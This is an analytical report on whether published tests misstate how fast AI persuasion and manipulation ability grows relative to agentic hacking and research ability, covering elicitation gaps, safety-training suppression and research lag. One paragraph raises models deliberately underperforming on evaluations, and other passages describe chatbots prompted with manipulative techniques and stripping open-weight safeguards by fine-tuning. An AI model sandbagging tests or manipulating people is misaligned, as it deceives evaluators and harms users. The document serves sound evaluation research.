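Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction in September 2025 by adding a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A representative said the company had built new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the manipulation level but still labels it exploratory. It adds earlier warning levels for weapons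 and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation.

### Tests of both abilities on the same models

Google's tests come closest to a direct comparison because they measure manipulation and agent ability in the same models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people. Some talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the subject. Google compared how often people in each group changed their beliefs, or were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

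Google reports the result as an odds ratio. Suppose 20% of the people who read flashcards changed their minds, which gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. With an odds ratio of 3.6, the odds for people who talked with the chatbot would be 3.6 times as high, or 0.9, so 47% of them would have changed their minds.

The agents got much more help. For hacking, Google used a scaffold that prompted the model to plan and let it run commands, write scripts and search the web. The model had 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, it had 16 attempts of two hours each, and on most tasks only the best one counted.

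Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, up from six for Gemini 2.5 models, but its effect on beliefs and behavior was not significantly different. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) shows a similar pattern for the next model. The RE-Bench score rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 matches a solution written by a human expert, while the highest odds ratio for changing beliefs stayed at 3.6.

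There are several reasons to doubt the apparent pattern of agent ability growing while manipulation stands still. The manipulation test is imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro's odds of changing a belief averaged about twice those of Gemini 2.5, and even that difference could have been due to chance. The trend also relies on the highest of several odds ratios, which is a noisy measure.

The number of attempts could affect the hacking trend too, because Google varied it by model. A model with a 2% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. If newer models got more attempts, some of their measured progress came from the extra attempts.

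More reasoning may raise a model's RE-Bench score but lower its manipulation score. Google ran both tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which gives the model more time to reason and probably helps with research tasks. But in FAR.AI's test, Gemini 3 Pro was much less likely to try to promote harmful acts when it reasoned more. Deep Think could therefore also have made Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely to try to manipulate people, though Google's results don't show whether it did.

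Some of the unequal elicitation effort is justified, because a hacker can retry an attack but a campaign can't restart a conversation with the same voter. A fair comparison would test each ability with the help a real attacker could use, which may mean allowing different numbers of attempts.

Google did not estimate how far either score fell short of the model's ability, and no published study appears to have done so for both abilities in the same models. To compare growth, such a study would need at least eight scores, because it would have to test two generations of models on both abilities at two levels of elicitation.

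xAI put less effort into its manipulation test. For xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it used only MakeMeSay, the game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for Grok 4. Over the same period, xAI's success rate on Cybench's hacking challenges rose from 43% to 53%. xAI had not yet applied its safeguards in either test, so these figures suggest that manipulation fell by more than a third while hacking improved by almost a quarter.

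But Grok 4.20 was also one of the AI systems that together out-persuaded world championship debaters in the 2026 experiments. xAI itself calls MakeMeSay a particularly simple test of manipulation, and Grok's declining score in a word game is weak evidence of how well it can argue with a person. A forecaster who relied only on developers' reports could easily conclude that AI persuasion had stopped improving.

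### How far published studies trail the best models

University and government researchers have tested persuasion much more thoroughly than these companies have, in tens of thousands of conversations with real people. But the models they test may be out of date by the time the studies are published.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured this delay across 18,574 papers that tested language models. It compared each paper's main model with the best public model at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's general capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about a third more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was widening by 4.07 points a year.

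The true gap may be smaller. Most papers do not give the dates of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a score for the model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates are often too late, or researchers who report dates also tend to use better models.

A growing lag can flatten a trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart and differ by 7.9 points on the index, a rate of about ten points a year. If the best models improve at that rate while the gap widens by four points a year, the models in a typical paper improve only about 60% as fast. In general, if d is the lag in years and d′ is its growth per year, then for steady progress

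measured growth = (1 − d′) × true growth

If the analyst dates each result by when the test or paper appeared, a lag that grows by three months each year makes the trend understate progress by a quarter. Dating results by each model's release avoids this error, but the trend then has no points for the newest models.

The audit also found that papers leave out important details about elicitation. Only 21.2% of the papers on reasoning models with full text available reported whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that small shortfalls can multiply. If each of nine settings, such as the prompt, the tools and the amount of reasoning, lets a model show 95% of its ability, together they let it show 63%. At 90% each, the result is 39%. The calculation assumes that the settings act independently, which they often don't, since more reasoning can partly make up for a poor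 scaffold.

The audit covers medicine, coding, law, education and scientific reasoning, so it doesn't show whether persuasion studies lag further behind than agent tests do. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in cybersecurity or mathematics, and notes that persuasion studies before June 2026 covered only models from 2024 and 2025.

The best persuasion research no longer seems to lag further behind new models than agentic research does. The experiments with expert persuaders and AISI's study of inference compute both appeared in June 2026, and both included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The larger difference is how often researchers repeat the tests. METR adds new models to a continuing series, while large persuasion experiments appear perhaps once or twice a year and change their design each time. The persuasion trend therefore has fewer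 data points, and they are harder to compare.

### The case that agent growth is overstated

The argument that measured trends exaggerate the growth of agent ability relative to persuasion has four premises:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Safety training lowers measured persuasion | Supported for harmful and false claims, untested for ordinary policy issues |
| This suppression grows with each generation | Mixed |
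| Agent elicitation improves, so the agent gap shrinks | Mixed |
| Nothing else offsets these changes | Untested overall, and false for some comparisons |

Safety training can almost certainly lower a persuasion score. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it mostly argued against them. This may matter less for the main persuasion trends, which use ordinary political issues, because Kowal and colleagues found that several leading models from 2025 attempted persuasion on nearly every controversial topic tested. A model may still comply but argue less forcefully than it could. The only direct test of this, the GPT-4o conspiracy experiment, was too imprecise to settle the question.

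Evidence that suppression is growing varies by developer and topic. Kowal and colleagues found that suppression has grown for extreme acts at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Google. Anthropic's models have also become less likely to refuse ordinary political prompts.

Falling refusal rates do not show that suppression is shrinking, because developers may be replacing refusals with milder answers. OpenAI adopted this method for GPT-5, and xAI says it used similar techniques in some areas when it trained Grok 4.20. If the method spreads to political persuasion, suppression could grow while refusals fall. So far nobody has measured how much answers have softened over several generations of models.

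The claim about agents has stronger support on some benchmarks than on others. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 was about 3.2 doublings with simple scaffolds but only 1.6 with the best ones. A trend based on simple scaffolds would have overstated the growth rate of agent ability by a factor of two.

METR's time horizons probably contain much less of this error. If latent ability means what the best known method can achieve at each date, a new scaffold can raise both the latent and measured scores. Better elicitation therefore shrinks the gap only if testers are catching up with the best method.

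The last premise is the weakest, because changes in persuasion research and in token budgets can have the opposite effect. Models might also deliberately underperform in one kind of test more than in another. Developers have begun to look for this, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers it in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. There is no evidence on whether deliberate underperformance affects persuasion and agent scores differently.

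The conclusion could still be true if some of the premises are false. Measured trends overstate agent growth relative to persuasion growth whenever the persuasion gap grows faster than the agent gap, each measured as a share of that ability's latent growth. This can happen even when both gaps are shrinking, if the agent gap shrinks faster. Showing that suppression is not growing therefore weakens the argument but doesn't prove that the bias has disappeared.

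### The case that agent growth is understated

The opposite argument starts from improvements in persuasion experiments. Live conversation and better prompts shrank the elicitation gap, measured against 2025 techniques, from six or seven points to about one.

These changes can explain about five points of the 7.8-point rise from GPT-4o's short messages to the AI systems of 2026, which leaves at most 2.8 points for better models. On that estimate, measured growth was at least 2.8 times the growth in ability.

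Fixed token budgets can make agents appear to improve more slowly than they do. AISI found that its cybersecurity trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the larger budget shows latent ability, a tester who uses the smaller one records only 1 / 1.6, or 63%, of the growth. An analyst who combined the smaller-budget trend with the mixed persuasion studies would calculate a ratio of agent growth to persuasion growth less than a quarter of its true value (0.63 / 2.8 = 0.22).

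That is an extreme case, and AISI's 60% figure may be too high. An analyst could also avoid both errors by comparing only persuasion studies with the same design and giving agents enough tokens, as METR tries to. Still, the persuasion part of the argument is better supported than the claim that suppression is growing. Researchers randomly assigned the prompts within their experiments, so the gain from better prompting is well established.

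Whether the persuasion gap is widening depends heavily on which methods count as the stronger level of elicitation. The gap could be widening when measured against methods that researchers have not yet tested, such as months of conversation under a false name.

### The case for constant gaps

Both gaps might also be roughly constant. Among recent models, commercial scaffolds have not lengthened METR's time horizons much. Personal information adds less than a point to the persuasive effect, and removing GPT-4o's safeguards made no clear difference. On ordinary policy issues, compliance was already close to complete in 2025, so refusals can do little to distort later growth. If both gaps are roughly constant, both trends would have about the right slope but the wrong levels.

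The evidence for a constant gap is mostly that imprecise tests detected no change. METR's comparison of scaffolds and the GPT-4o experiment could both have missed moderate differences, and neither measured the gap over several model generations. A constant gap is a reasonable starting assumption for studies that keep the same design, but it is clearly wrong for a persuasion trend that begins with short messages and ends with conversations.

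### How the gaps combine

Five combinations cover most of the plausible cases. A plus sign means that the gap is widening and a minus sign that it is narrowing:

| What changes | Persuasion gap | Agent gap | Agent growth relative to persuasion appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training suppresses more, and test scaffolds catch up with the best | + | − | Too fast |
| Persuasion experiments improve, and token budgets stay fixed | − | + | Too slow |
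| Neither test falls further behind or catches up | 0 | 0 | Correct |
| Safety training suppresses more, and token budgets stay fixed | + | + | Too fast if the persuasion gap widens faster |
| Persuasion experiments and test scaffolds both improve | − | − | Too fast if the agent gap narrows faster |

In the last two rows, "faster" again means faster as a share of each ability's latent growth. The figures for SWE-bench and the mixed persuasion studies are an example of both elicitation gaps narrowing. Measured agent growth was about twice the true rate and measured persuasion growth was at least 2.8 times the true rate, so the measured ratio of agent growth to persuasion growth was at most 0.7 of the true ratio. The comparison therefore understated agents' progress relative to persuasion, even though the simple scaffolds had exaggerated agents' progress on its own.

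An analyst can often tell which row applies from how the tests changed. When successive public models are asked to promote extremism, suppression is likely to grow at OpenAI and Anthropic. The agent gap probably widens across a series of hacking tests with a small, fixed budget. Without such details, the analyst can't predict the direction of the bias.

### Levels, growth and the order of thresholds

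The direction of the error is much easier to predict for each score alone than for the comparison. A model that scores well under test conditions has shown it can do the task, but one that scores badly might do better with more help. Persuasion and agent scores are therefore usually lower limits on what a model could do in a similar setting. They can still overstate what it achieves in the real world, where voters ignore messages and office tasks are poorly specified.

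For growth rates, no such rule exists. Each gap can widen or narrow, and the evidence includes examples of both.

The order in which abilities cross thresholds depends on both the size of the gaps and the speed of progress. If persuasion grows by two points a year, which is only a rough guess, a constant one-point gap would delay the measured crossing by six months. Time horizons double every 3.6 months, so the agent gap would have to exceed 1.7 doublings to cause a longer delay. METR's check of Opus 4.5 suggests the gap is much smaller, at least the part that extra tokens would close, so its chart probably lags less than a persuasion chart would.

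AISI's cybersecurity results are less favorable to agents. The gap between small and large budgets was about 2.8 doublings, and the low-budget horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days. If that growth continued, the low-budget test would record a crossing about six to eight months late, similar to the delay for persuasion. The tests could therefore reverse the order of two crossings only a few months apart.

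Elicitation gaps matter less once a test has shown that an ability crossed a threshold. AI systems have already out-persuaded expert debaters and canvassers in text conversations, and better elicitation could widen their lead but not undo the result. It is still uncertain which ability crosses first for thresholds that neither has visibly reached, and for thresholds that a company has never defined.

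### Public, helpful-only and fine-tuned models

The likely bias also depends on which version of a model researchers test. The case that agent growth is overstated is strongest for public models, because their safety training can suppress persuasion while barely affecting ordinary software tasks. But a public model's refusals should count in its score if researchers want to measure what most users can get from it. Suppression is a measurement error only if the score is meant to show what the model could do for someone who gets around its safeguards.

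Using a helpful-only model removes most of the suppression, so the first two premises of that case no longer hold. The remaining bias depends on how prompts, formats, scaffolds and token budgets have changed. Because persuasion experiments have improved so much, a trend in helpful-only models that mixes old and new designs would probably understate growth in agentic capability relative to persuasion.

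Anyone with enough data and computing power can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and train it further, so plain tests can miss a great deal of both its persuasive and agentic ability. In the earlier examples, a reward model added about three points to the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, and reinforcement learning in a scaffold raised another small model's agent score by about one doubling on METR's curves. If persuasion grows by two points a year and time horizons double every 3.6 months, these gains equal about 18 months of progress in persuasion and less than four months in agentic ability. The comparison is rough because the models, tests and training methods differed.

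This suggests that when the weights are public, plain tests could detect dangerous persuasion much later than dangerous agent ability. It is weaker evidence about growth rates. The reward model helped much less with models that OpenAI and xAI had already trained for general use. If open-weight models are now getting better general training, further training for persuasion may add less than it used to. The persuasion gap would then be narrowing, and plain tests would overstate how fast persuasion is growing while still understating how persuasive someone could make the model.
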